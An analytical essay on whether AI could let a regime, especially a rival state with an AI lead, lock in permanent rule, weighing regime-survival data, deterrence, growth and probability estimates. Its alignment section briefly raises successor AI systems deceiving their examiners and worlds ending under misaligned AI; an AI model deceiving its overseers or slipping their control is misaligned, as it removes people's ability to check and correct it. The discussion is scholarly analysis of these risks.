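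This last step depends on the paper's assumption that the institution already dominates the world. A dominant regime could make sure that its loyal AI systems far outnumbered all potential opponents, but a regime without dominance would face other states with loyal AI systems of their own. Even for a dominant regime, the paper's main uncertainty is hacking, since a very centralised world might have flaws that an attacker could exploit everywhere at once.

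They call the arguments about storing information and fending off disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, but think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These judgements are about whether lock-in is feasible, so a reader could accept them all and still think it very unlikely.

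### What ended earlier regimes

Governments have always fallen sooner or later, which seems to count against the idea that AI could make one permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply by listing four causes of past instability and asking whether each would still operate in a regime with AI.

| Cause | Past examples | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Spanish conquerors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. | Very little inside one country. The threat disappears only if the regime dominates the world or joins a world government. |
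| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died. | AI-assisted medicine might stop ageing. AI systems don't age, and spare copies protect them from accidents and assassins. |
| Social and technological change | Farming favoured hierarchy. Printing helped Protestantism to spread. | Change would probably speed up at first. It could stop mattering once a regime was too dominant for any new idea or invention to unseat it. |
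| Rebellion | Soldiers staged coups or stood aside while others did. | Loyal machines would replace the soldiers. Surveillance and overwhelming force would deter everyone else. |

Research suggests that a dictator's ageing threatens a regime less than it seems to. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (ScienceBlog, 2016) describes a study by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. When dictators left in other ways, including coups and civil wars, the figure was only 43%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a dictator secure enough to die in office probably leaves a secure regime behind, and a coup may itself end the regime. Still, the study weakens Caplan's claim that succession was the great weakness of totalitarian rule, at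 least as a claim about who holds power. The claim still holds for a regime's values, because Stalin's and Mao's successors did relax control.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how long dictators would rule if they never aged. He explains his method in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used data on when political leaders lost power to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor such as age changes the risk of an event. He then removed the effect of age. The average dictator, who rules for about 12 years or more, gained only another four years. Sandberg says that few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to "the other scary people they surround themselves with". Caplan, in contrast, had estimated an 80% chance that an unageing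 Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

Both could be right, since an average is a poor guide to someone as ruthless as Stalin. Sandberg's figure of four years also depends on the dictator's colleagues remaining a threat to him. If loyal machines made a palace coup impossible, old age would become one of the main causes of a dictator's rule ending, and stopping aging would add much more than four years.

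### How small the annual hazard would have to be

One way to measure how permanent a regime is is by its annual hazard, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard stays constant at *h*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A regime with even odds of lasting 50 years therefore has an annual hazard of 1 − 0.5^(1/50), or about 1.4%. Cutting that hazard tenfold would give the regime even odds of lasting about 500 years. Even odds of lasting a million years would require a hazard of about 0.00007%, some 20,000 times lower than 1.4%.

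For comparison, *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) estimates that dictatorships had an average 3.7% chance of collapsing each year between 2001 and 2017, not counting regimes that foreign armies overthrew.

| Annual hazard | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (average dictatorship, 2001–2017) | 18 years | 2% |
| 1.4% | 50 years | 25% |
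| 0.7% | 100 years | 50% |
| 0.14% | 500 years | 87% |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | More than 99.9% |

The domestic claim is that a rival's rulers could hold their own country for a century. To have even odds of doing so, they would need to cut their annual risk of losing power to about a fifth of the recent average. Even odds of lasting a million years would require cutting it more than 50,000-fold. AI could easily make the first cut possible and still fall far short of the second.

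Separate hazards also add up, so a regime's total hazard can't fall below the largest one it fails to remove. Suppose that foreign enemies account for a tenth of a 1.4% annual hazard. A regime that eliminated every domestic danger would still face a hazard of 0.14% a year, which gives it about even odds of lasting 500 years. Natural disasters matter over much longer periods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently destroying civilisation. Under that risk alone, a regime would have even odds of lasting only about 700,000 years, so one with even odds of lasting a million years would have to withstand natural disasters better than humanity can now.

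AI might raise a regime's annual risk of falling as well as lower it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. If political shocks also came ten times as often, a regime that became a tenth as likely to fall to each one would face the same annual risk as before. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such turmoil and see it as a reason for rulers to invest in stability early, since they might need it just to survive for their natural lifespans.

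The constant hazard is a simplification that may make lock-in look harder than it is. A regime could use each safe period to make the next one safer. Suppose its hazard starts at 1.4% a year and halves every 50 years. It has a 50% chance of surviving the first 50 years, then a 71% chance of surviving the next 50, then 84%, and so on. Multiplied together, these give the regime a 25% chance of lasting forever, even though its initial hazard was quite ordinary.

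Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. An analyst who is sure that a regime's hazard is 1.4% a year should give it about one chance in a million of lasting 1,000 years. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has reduced the hazard almost to zero, she should give it about one chance in ten. Her forecast depends almost entirely on whether AI has reduced the hazard that much, which she can't learn from past regimes.

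### What studies of real regimes found

Surveillance used to take many people. Frantz and colleagues note that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, and most dictatorships could never build such an organisation. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI is dramatically reducing the cost and labour of mass surveillance. So researchers can already look for signs that AI helps regimes survive.

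The typical dictatorship governed for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for almost 25 years since then, according to Frantz and colleagues. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell before 2001 but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while protests' share rose from 16% to 23%. A tool that prevents protests would therefore be more useful to a dictator now than in 1970.

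To test whether digital tools do this, the three political scientists combined six expert ratings, covering practices such as internet filtering and social media monitoring, into an index of digital repression. When a regime's score rose by one unit, which is a little more than one standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. Regimes that increased digital repression also increased torture and political killings, perhaps because they had a better idea of whom to target.

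The effect on survival is much less clear. Frantz and colleagues compared regimes and found that one more unit of digital repression was associated with an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. If that estimate is right, one more unit would reduce the average annual risk from 3.7% to 2.4%, and a regime would have an even chance of surviving about 29 years instead of 18. But the result was not statistically significant when they used other standard methods. They also checked whether a given regime became safer as it increased its own digital repression, and found an effect close to zero. This second comparison deserves more weight, because the first may only reflect that stable regimes are the ones able to build and run systems for digital repression.

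The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps local police prevent unrest. They matched records of protests and other unrest with government purchases in each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019 (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*).

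Beraja and colleagues found that police buy more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison could therefore make AI look as if it caused protests, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. They applied a statistical procedure to 18 weather measurements to find the conditions in which unrest was most likely to break out locally on days when it was also happening elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

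A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and a comparable increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other government departments made a difference, which suggests that the result does not just reflect well-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, which is a small, early case of machines replacing enforcers. However, the estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI, at least not yet.

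None of this evidence measures whether AI could make a regime permanent. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest from one quarter to the next, and a country can have fewer protests without its government becoming any harder to overthrow. The facial recognition systems they studied still needed police officers to make the arrests, so the study can't show what would happen if machines replaced the officers.

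Even perfect data on recent regimes would cover far too few years to establish very long lock-in. Frantz and colleagues counted 41 collapses at an average rate of 3.8% a year, which implies about 1,100 years of rule across all the regimes they studied. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event never happens in *n* trials, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If none of those regimes had collapsed, the rule would put the risk of collapse below about 0.27% a year, which is enough to show even odds of lasting around 250 years. Showing even odds of lasting a million years would take more than 4 million years of combined rule without a collapse. Arguments for and against very long lock-in therefore have to rest on reasoning about how the technology would work.

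### Competition and the meaning of "forever"

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that reasoning in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of a book in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could let a ruling ideology last as long as civilisation does. Hanson objects that something can be immortal without being stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software does not age, yet programmers keep changing it, and it "consistently rots". Immortal beings could also go on competing without any of them taking control. Hanson argues that lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and also take over the world. The only thing he thinks could even remotely do this is a single AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he doubts that will happen.

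Part of this objection has a good answer. Firms and nations change partly because new people keep joining them, and a regime staffed with copies of one tested system would avoid this. Software usually rots because the machines and programs around it change, and a regime that controlled everything around its software could prevent that. But only a regime without serious rivals would have that much control, so the answer depends on the dominance that Hanson doubts anyone will achieve.

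In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who had made an argument similar to MacAskill's, replies to earlier criticism from Hanson's blog. He agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but suggests three ways it might end anyway. A country a few months ahead in developing AI that automates science could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and consolidate power on Earth. The great powers could divide up the galaxy and commit to not attacking one another. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

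The agreement is the most interesting of these for judging a rival's lead, because it would allow lock-in without a winner. Several regimes could each become permanent at home behind a truce that none wanted to break, much like the stalemate Orwell expected between nuclear powers. The truce would have to last as long as the regimes did, with as small a chance of failing in any given year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that states might jointly build AI systems with the weapons and the motivation to enforce such a bargain. Rivals might not trust one another enough to give AI systems that much power.

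Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument and says he is far from confident in his thinking. He also relies on informal notes by Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with two others, so his support for the idea is not independent of that paper.

Hanson also questions the word "forever". He thinks true permanence is not at issue, because even a power that ruled the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also treat aliens as the thing most likely to upset an otherwise locked-in world. But for someone worried about a rival state, a tyranny that lasts a billion years is no better than one that never ends, so Hanson's doubts about takeover weaken the argument much more than this objection does.

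### Whether AI systems would keep their aims

AI alignment remains imperfect in 2026. Companies can train a model to behave as they want most of the time, but they can't yet prove that it will do so in situations they haven't tested. If that never improves, a ruler who handed his army to machines could lose control of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a world that failed to solve alignment would probably end up under misaligned AI, so the failure would prevent a tyrant from making his rule permanent but wouldn't bring back ordinary politics.

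There is also very little experience to go on. ChatGPT has been available to the public for only four years, and nobody has seen an advanced AI system govern anything for a decade, let alone keep the same aims throughout. Companies usually replace a model with a better one within a year or two. For a regime that relied on AI, each replacement would be a succession. The regime would have to make sure that the new system had the same aims as the old one, and the new system might be clever enough to deceive its examiners. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each generation only slightly more capable than the last and having many copies of the old system check the new one, though they present this as a hope rather than a proven method.

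A dominant regime could avoid the problem by never upgrading its AI, but if a regime with rivals did this, its army would soon be obsolete. Foreign competition is therefore dangerous to a locked-in regime even in peacetime, because it forces the regime to keep changing the AI it depends on, and any change could go wrong.

Some of these difficulties do not apply to the domestic claim. A ruling party that only wants to stay in power needs machines that obey orders and that its engineers can check and replace for about a century, which is much easier than building machines that preserve a philosophy for a million years. Even with obedient machines, the party would still have to control who gives the orders. Soldiers who refuse to fire would no longer be a danger, but an official who stole the access codes might be. So might two heirs who each claimed to be the lawful ruler, because a perfectly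 obedient army would serve whichever of them it recognised.

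## Estimating the chance that a rival's lead ends in lock-in

AI may be able to make a regime very durable, but the argument's third premise claims more than that. It holds that if a rival gains an AI lead, there is a substantial chance that the lead will end in lock-in. For that to happen across the whole world, five things would have to be true:

1. The lead lasts or grows instead of shrinking as other states catch up.
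2. It becomes a decisive advantage.
3. The rival's power reaches beyond its own borders.
4. The rival's leaders want to fix the outcome for good.
5. Their attempt works.

Lock-in inside the rival's own country depends mainly on what its leaders want and whether they succeed, since a regime can police its own people without the world's best AI.

Most of these writers mean China when they discuss a rival, and China is currently behind. Amodei ranks it second to the United States in AI and thinks it is the country most likely to take the lead. A Chinese lead is therefore hypothetical, and the best evidence about how one would develop comes from the lead American companies hold now.

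### Whether a lead would last or grow

AI already helps to build the next generation of AI, so the country with the best system might also improve its AI fastest. This idea is central to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers expect that once AI does nearly all AI research, the speed of progress will depend on the quality of that AI, so even a small gap would keep widening.

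The best evidence for such a loop comes from Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

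Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. MacAskill, more cautiously, puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" starts within ten years at over one in three in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*.

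A speed-up helps the leader only if the follower does not get the same speed-up soon afterwards. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's pace doubles. If the follower never speeds up, then over the next year the leader will make 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the gap will grow from three months' worth to 15. But if the follower also doubles its pace on reaching the point where the leader did, the gap will settle at six months' worth. The follower will still be three months behind on the calendar, because at the doubled pace it will make six months' worth of progress in three.

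So far, followers have stayed close. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Closed models are those that companies keep on their own computers. The gap depends on the test, though. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the figure from private tests may be more accurate.

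Both comparisons leave out unreleased models. They also describe a world in which the leaders sell access to their best systems, which lets followers study those systems and train on their answers. A state that meant to turn its lead into power would probably keep its best system secret, so the follower would have to work out more for itself. Money also matters. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to fund the next round of investment.

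A Chinese lead of several months is therefore easy to imagine, but it is harder to imagine that lead growing without limit. For that to happen, the United States would have to fail to start its own loop of AI-driven research, and its companies already appear to have the beginnings of one.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

A country that is years ahead in AI might still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed country. Amodei doubts the nuclear deterrent would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He also wonders whether a democracy would fire nuclear missiles at a country that had attacked it only with drones. He is not certain that any of this would work, but he considers the stakes too high to assume it would fail.

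The political scientist James Fearon takes the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that an attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against whatever survived. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37%. An attacker could build in some redundancy, but the defender could add decoys.

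A perfect missile defence might not help either, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Fearon points out that smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could move its missile submarines into a large lake. Hacking the enemy's command systems would disable its weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

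His best evidence is North Korea. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America, despite its vastly greater wealth, has not persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. This partly answers Amodei's worry about drones, since a country facing conquest usually cares more about the result than its attacker does.

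Amodei and Fearon are both uncertain about what AI will be able to do. Amodei is thinking about a defender, who can't be sure that the deterrent will work, but a leader planning an attack can't be sure that the deterrent will fail. Even a 5% chance of losing Beijing or Shanghai is a strong reason not to try. Fearon therefore has the better argument about whether a lead would bring world conquest. A reckless leader might still convince himself that a strike would succeed and attack, but a nuclear war would be more likely to ruin his regime than to make it permanent.

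Fearon acknowledges a gap in his case. He does not know what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officials who control nuclear weapons. He thinks such mind control is fanciful, but nobody has shown that it is impossible. His argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that has them, and just nine states have nuclear weapons. He accepts that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore let China dominate a region without giving it a decisive advantage over the United States.

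### Reaching other countries without conquering them

A rival whose economy grew much faster than everyone else's might not need to defeat other countries. Amodei has suggested that AI might make sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year possible. Suppose a country starts with a fifth of world output and grows at 20% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. It would produce half of the world's output after about nine years and nine-tenths after about 23. No country would have to become poorer in absolute terms, and war might never seem justified.

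The calculation assumes that the rest of the world goes without the technology for two decades, which is hard to believe when followers are now a few months behind. A rival that outgrew other countries also wouldn't necessarily rule them. A rival with nine-tenths of world output could buy most of the world's computers and raw materials, but a nuclear-armed democracy with a share of the remaining tenth could still govern itself.

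A rival could turn economic strength into control if other countries ran their banks, power grids and armies on its AI. It could threaten to switch the AI off, or secretly train it to be loyal to the rival. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that a state with much better AI could use threats alone to make others hand over critical systems. But a country can avoid becoming dependent by using a worse system. That sacrifice is small if the alternative is three months behind but large if it is ten years behind, so dependence becomes a serious danger only if the lead grows.

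Propaganda is harder to measure. Amodei thinks it might be possible to take over countries with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving them a clear occasion for a nuclear response. But Fearon thinks that because many governments, groups and individuals would use the same tools, the likely result is more distrust and division, as social media has already produced, rather than agreement with any one source. Division might still help a rival by making democracies less able to act together, but it would not give the rival control over what they did.

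In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how settling space could lead to lock-in. He calculates that sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. Under a first-come, first-served rule, a brief lead on Earth could therefore decide who owns nearly everything, even if the leader conquered no other country.

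This route depends on several technologies that do not exist. MacAskill's energy figure, one minute of the Sun's output, is more than 30 million years' worth of humanity's current energy use. A country would need an enormous industry in space before it could launch such a fleet, and other countries would probably notice it being built. They could object, join in or build their own.

Space settlement is only one of the mechanisms that MacAskill thinks could lock in the course of the future. Some would give people more control over what comes after them. Rulers might stop ageing or leave AI systems to enforce a constitution, parents or governments might choose the next generation's values, and believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith. Other mechanisms would remove the shocks that have disrupted such control in the past. One power might rule everywhere,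 defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving, or inventors might eventually run out of important things to invent.

He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, and an observer now thinks the two are equally likely. The variance is then 2,500. It would fall by a third on average if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance of changing nothing. It would also fall by a third if the century were certain to raise the probability of one outcome or the other to about 79%.

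MacAskill's estimate is therefore not a one-in-three chance of lock-in, and certainly not of tyranny. It includes good outcomes. He suggests, for example, that AI might carry the liberal values of the American constitution far into the future. An autocratic rival's lead is one of many events that could contribute to the total.

Caplan's estimates of the chance of lasting world totalitarianism are guesses, but they differ by a factor of up to 250 depending on how many countries stay independent. 80,000 Hours quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowers the chance to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

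### What China's leaders want

There is strong evidence that China's leaders want to keep their party in power at home. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018. In a speech to officials that leaked in early 2013, he blamed the fall of the Soviet Communist Party partly on its loss of control over the army, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. Robot soldiers would be an obvious way to guard against such a loss of control. Amodei says the party has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs.

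Judging the danger a government poses to foreigners requires looking at how aggressive it is abroad, because repression at home does not show a wish to rule others. Many autocrats have treated their own people brutally and left their neighbours alone, and some democracies have invaded distant countries.

The evidence on that question is mixed. China claims Taiwan, has not ruled out taking it by force, and has built military bases on artificial islands in disputed waters. In another speech in 2013, Xi told party officials that capitalism would eventually die out and socialism would win, though he expected this to take a long time. On the other hand, China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it officially opposes interference in other countries' affairs. Its territorial claims are all in its own region. The evidence supports an ambition to dominate East Asia much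 better than an ambition to govern Europe or America forever.

Past behaviour may be a poor guide to what a much stronger China would do, since leaders who avoid conquest when it is hard might choose it if it became easy. 80,000 Hours notes that states have made almost no explicit attempts to seize large territories for almost 50 years, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that such attempts could resume. Amadori and colleagues explain that a state with a decisive advantage could use it to shut down every other AI program. China's leaders might do this for fear of being overtaken, even if they had no interest in how foreigners lived. MacAskill argues that people with almost any goal have a reason to hold on to power, because they need it to protect what they value.

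The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to impose a permanent settlement, but it had so few bombs that its restraint is only weak evidence about what a state with a decisive advantage would do. MacAskill's argument applies to any leading state, whatever its form of government, so it can't show that China in particular is dangerous.

### Whether the attempt would work

Even if everything else went the rival's way, an attempt at permanent rule could still fail. The technical methods might work, but the regime would have to apply them to AI more capable than any it had used before, perhaps while racing to stay ahead. Other governments would also have strong reasons to resist, and 80,000 Hours cites this expected resistance as one reason it thinks success is unlikely.

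David Althaus, who has written about long-term risks from malevolent leaders, is less sure that everyone would resist. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, he observes that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. They account for perhaps 20–25% of the world economy, and he thinks a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future. He considers it very unlikely that a totalitarian regime will control most of humanity's future, but he sees a chance of perhaps more than 1% that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of it and cause vast suffering there. Such a coalition could keep its share without leading in AI, as long as it was hard to conquer.

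MacAskill gives another reason to think that an attempt at lock-in might succeed. A ruler who could choose the values of future citizens, human or artificial, could make sure that they approved of him. Nobody would then want to rebel, so he would not need spies or secret police. But he would first have to hold power until he had replaced the existing population.

### Stephen Clare's estimate

Stephen Clare, who wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, estimated in its *Why Orwell would hate AI* (August 2024) that the chance of permanent totalitarianism was far below 1%. He had reached his original figure of 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000, by multiplying three guesses: a 10% chance that someone would build AI that gave its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state would build it first or that the first state to build it would become totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state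 could use it to stay in power forever.

Clare raised his estimate after readers commented on it, so the profile now has different numbers. *Stable totalitarianism*, the version that 80,000 Hours posted on a discussion forum in October 2024, already has the new figures. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will try it, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The result is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330, over roughly the next century. The estimate grew a hundredfold within months, though no experiment or historical discovery explains the change. The questions also changed, and the new calculation covers any leader or group that tries, including one that seizes power in a democracy.

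Neither version gives the chance that a rival's lead ends in lock-in. Clare's original 3% is mostly a guess about who will get the decisive AI first. If we assume a totalitarian rival is first, the 3% becomes 100%. The 10% still applies, because a rival can lead in AI without anyone ever building a system that gives a decisive edge. The estimate is then 10% × 1%, or 0.1%.

A more worried analyst might think there is a 50% chance that AI will give a decisive edge and a 20% chance that the rival will then lock in its rule, for an overall chance of 10%.

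| | Clare's original figures | Rival assumed to be first | Rival assumed to be first, higher guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives its owner a decisive edge | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| A totalitarian state has it first | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| That state locks in its rule | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Result | 0.003% | 0.1% | 10% |

The last two results differ by a factor of 100, but ordinary disagreements about each step could produce that gap. If all five steps from a lead to lock-in were equally likely, a 25% chance for each would give an overall chance of about 0.1%, and a 63% chance for each would give about 10%. Two sensible people could easily disagree by that much about whether a lead would grow or what China's leaders want.

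An analyst who can't decide between the two sets of guesses should average their results, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she gives them equal weight, her estimate is about 5%. If she gives the higher set only one chance in ten of being right, it is about 1.1%. The higher set accounts for nearly all of her estimate in both cases, so she needs to be careful about how much weight she gives it. She shouldn't settle on 1% just because it is ten times the lower result and a tenth of the higher one, or assume that the truth lies between the two results, since both could be too high or too low.

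Lock-in after a rival's lead is unlikely on either set of guesses. But even a 0.1% risk of a worldwide, permanent outcome is large, and it justifies cheap precautions such as guarding AI laboratories against theft. An argument that holds at 10% but not at 0.1% needs better evidence for the higher figure than anyone has yet produced.

### Mistakes in combining the steps

People who make these estimates can easily count the same consideration twice. For example, an analyst might lower the chance of a decisive advantage because other states have nuclear weapons, then lower the chance of success because those nuclear-armed states would resist. She would make the same mistake if she multiplied Clare's newer 5% by a separate chance of gaining a decisive advantage, because the 5% already includes gaining one.

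She could also go wrong by treating the steps as independent. She should estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress becomes explosive. If it does, a lead has an 80% chance of growing, a growing lead has an 80% chance of becoming decisive, and a decisive lead has an 80% chance of extending the rival's power abroad. If it does not, each chance is 10%. The average for each step is 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives 9%. The correct chance of all three steps happening is almost 26%, because they tend to happen together or not at all.

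Something that makes one step more likely can also make another less likely. Neglecting safety can help a rival take the lead, but it may also make the rival less likely to control the AI it builds, and so less likely to establish lasting rule. A long list of steps can also make almost anything look improbable, especially if the analyst overlooks other ways to reach the same result. For instance, a totalitarian government might take over a world institution without ever having led in AI.

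The most common mistake is to treat a possible outcome as a likely one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with AGI *could* preserve itself for an extremely long time, and Amodei writes that AI *might* defeat nuclear deterrence. Both claims can be true even if lock-in is improbable. The chance of all five steps happening is about 3% if each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, and about 33% if each has an 80% chance.

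## Judging whether permanence strengthens the emergency case

Suppose that lock-in is possible and that a rival's lead might cause it. The argument's fourth premise holds that permanence would make a tyranny so much worse that even the prospect of one is a danger of Walzer's "unusual and horrifying kind". One way to test this is to compare a tyranny that ends after 50 years with one that never ends but is otherwise identical. If the threat of the endless one would excuse acts that the threat of the shorter one would not, permanence strengthens the case for an emergency. If both threats would excuse those acts, or neither would, permanence does not strengthen the case, however much worse the endless tyranny is.

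### Why a longer tyranny might be worse

The simplest argument multiplies the harm by its duration. If a tyranny ruled a constant population of 1.4 billion, people would live a total of 70 billion years under it over 50 years, and 7 trillion over 5,000 years. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a well-known argument for preventing human extinction assumes it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, which many people reject. The duration argument does not need this assumption, because future generations would exist under a locked-in tyranny and would live badly.

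The harm still depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the country would have spent half of those 5,000 years under other autocrats, lock-in would deprive it of 2,500 years of freedom. Most people in history have lived under rulers they could not vote out, so we can't assume the country would otherwise have stayed free the whole time.

Another argument is that permanence would end the chance of correcting mistakes, which is Aschenbrenner's own reason for preferring democracy. Economists call the value of being able to change a decision later "option value". Suppose a country must choose between two constitutions, each with a 50% chance of being the right one. The right one is worth 100 points to each generation and the wrong one nothing, and after one generation everybody will know which is which. A country that can switch expects 50 points in the first generation and 100 in the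 second, or 150 in total. A country that can't switch expects 50 in each, or 100 in total. The ability to switch is therefore worth 50 points over two generations, and 450 over ten, even before anyone knows whether the first choice was a mistake.

Option value depends on how likely people are to use the option. If the country has only a one-in-five chance of noticing a mistake and fixing it, the ability to switch is worth 10 points over two generations instead of 50. Option value is also easy to count twice. An analyst who compares 5,000 years of tyranny with 5,000 years in a free country that keeps fixing its mistakes has already included the benefit of fixing them, so she should not add option value separately. In this form, the correction argument mainly helps when she can't tell whether the regime that locks itself in will be good or bad.

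The ability to correct mistakes might also matter in a way that adding up harms doesn't capture. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, the philosopher Igor Primoratz (2011) argues that enslaving a people is not as bad as exterminating it, because enslavement is less terrible and because it is not final, since the enslaved "can always hope to be set free". He was not writing about AI, but under permanent lock-in that hope would be false. Enslavement by a regime that could never fall would have the finality that, in his view, helps make extermination worse.

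The third argument comes from a lecture that Walzer (1988) gave at the US Air Force Academy and published as *Emergency ethics*. It explains why leaders may do for a community what nobody may do to save a single life. Following Edmund Burke, Walzer describes a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He most wants to protect its "ongoingness", meaning people's ability to inherit a way of life and hand it on. He thinks only the destruction of humanity would be a greater loss than losing this.

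An ordinary conquest may only interrupt this partnership. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and returned in 1918, and in between Poles kept their language, their church and the idea of a Polish state. A locked-in foreign regime would make such a return impossible, so Walzer's argument seems to apply fully.

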